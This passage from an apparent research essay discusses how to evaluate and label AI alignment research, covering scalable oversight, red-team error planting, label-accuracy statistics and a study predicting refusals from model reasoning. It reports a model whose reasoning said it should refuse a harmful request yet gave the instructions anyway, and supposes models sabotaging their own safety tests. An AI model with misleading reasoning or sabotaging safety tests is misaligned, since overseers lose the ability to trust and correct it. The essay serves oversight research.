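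In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, a developer may learn of the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to notice than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were testing for.

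Debate and similar methods try to break a hard judgement into easier ones. But some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to ordinary models. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a judgement helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and say that nobody yet knows how far this holds for alignment research. Testing this would take a lot of expert time, because several experts would have to judge every part and the whole.

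Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects AI agents that do empirical research to do a huge amount of work testing and improving methods for evaluating research, including scalable oversight. This could help a great deal, since agents good at running experiments could compare hundreds of debate formats. But they would need questions with known answers to learn which format leads people to the truth.

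The experiments Bowkis and colleagues propose have the same requirement. In one, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team looks for them with AI help. This takes few resources and tests reviewers on realistic material. However, the red team can only plant errors that it or its agent could think of, so a high detection rate may be weak evidence that reviewers would catch mistakes that follow from an assumption everybody shares.

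### When nobody is an expert

For some judgements, there are no established experts to hire. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave reasoning models harmful requests and tested whether someone reading the models' written reasoning could predict if the final answer would refuse or comply. The reasoning can be misleading. In one case, a model's reasoning included statements that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but its final answer gave the instructions anyway.

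Seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models made predictions for 60 test items. Those who had first received 100 correctly labelled examples did worse than those who had received none. In interviews afterwards, the students seemed to have picked up on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning and its linking phrases. One said that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours, or 12 minutes each.

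A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) trained on the same 100 examples did better than any of the people and better than GPT-4.1, which had the examples in its prompt. The people and GPT-4.1 saw only the text, so part of the probe's advantage came from having better information. The experiment gave no sign that studying the examples made anyone an expert, though the apparent harm from studying them could be chance, since there were seven students in two groups and only 60 items.

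Chan and colleagues could get labels by letting the model finish and having an automated evaluator check the answer, so they did not need experts to supply them. If they had used the students' predictions as gold labels, the probe would have looked worse than it was. It therefore makes sense to test whether supposed experts do better than novices on items with known outcomes before paying for their labels. Many fuzzy tasks have no such items, so a team cannot tell whether its specialists are any good at the judgement it wants from them.

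### Would a few very good labels be enough?

The shortage may ease as models improve. Mallen and Belrose found that larger models tend to need fewer expert labels. If this continues, a laboratory could pay several leading specialists to spend days on each of a few dozen items, then train on those alone.

A result from Chen and colleagues seems to support the same conclusion. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. By comparison, published training procedures for open models have used from 300,000 to more than a million human or machine preferences.

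This is weaker evidence for the optimistic view than it looks. The 2,400 examples came from simple templates and public datasets, so the result shows that a small amount of training data can have a large effect, but not that a few expert labels can. The early version had already received some training with alignment-related data. The agent also chose its best attempt using the same audit that produced the 65%, which probably makes the comparison with the released model too favourable.

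Even if training eventually needs very few expert labels, measurement will still need many. The margin of error depends on the number of labeled items and the success rate, not on how fast the model learns. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, about 200 labels give a margin of 3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 3% one. A margin of 1 point would take more than 1,800 labels.

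There is still a good argument for spending more on each label. If a yes-or-no label is right with probability r and its errors are random, a true difference in accuracy between two models shrinks to:

measured difference = (2r − 1) × true difference

A 10-point difference appears as 4 points when labels are right 70% of the time, and as 9 points when they are right 95% of the time. The number of labels needed to detect the difference grows roughly with 1 / (2r − 1)², where r is the fraction of labels that are right, so one label at 95% accuracy is worth about five at 70%. A team should therefore be willing to pay up to five times as much for the better label, for example by giving experts more time, if that improves their accuracy this much. The case for better labels is stronger if the experts' errors are systematic, because buying more of the cheaper labels would not remove those errors.

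Some questions can also be answered with a few labels that each take a lot of expert time. One confirmed case of a model sabotaging its own safety test refutes the claim that it never does, so experts could reasonably spend weeks confirming such a case. They might also spend weeks deciding whether a benchmark measures deception, because the answer would affect the meaning of every score that agents later achieve on it. But twenty thoroughly checked items cannot show that sabotage is rare. If none of them contained sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.
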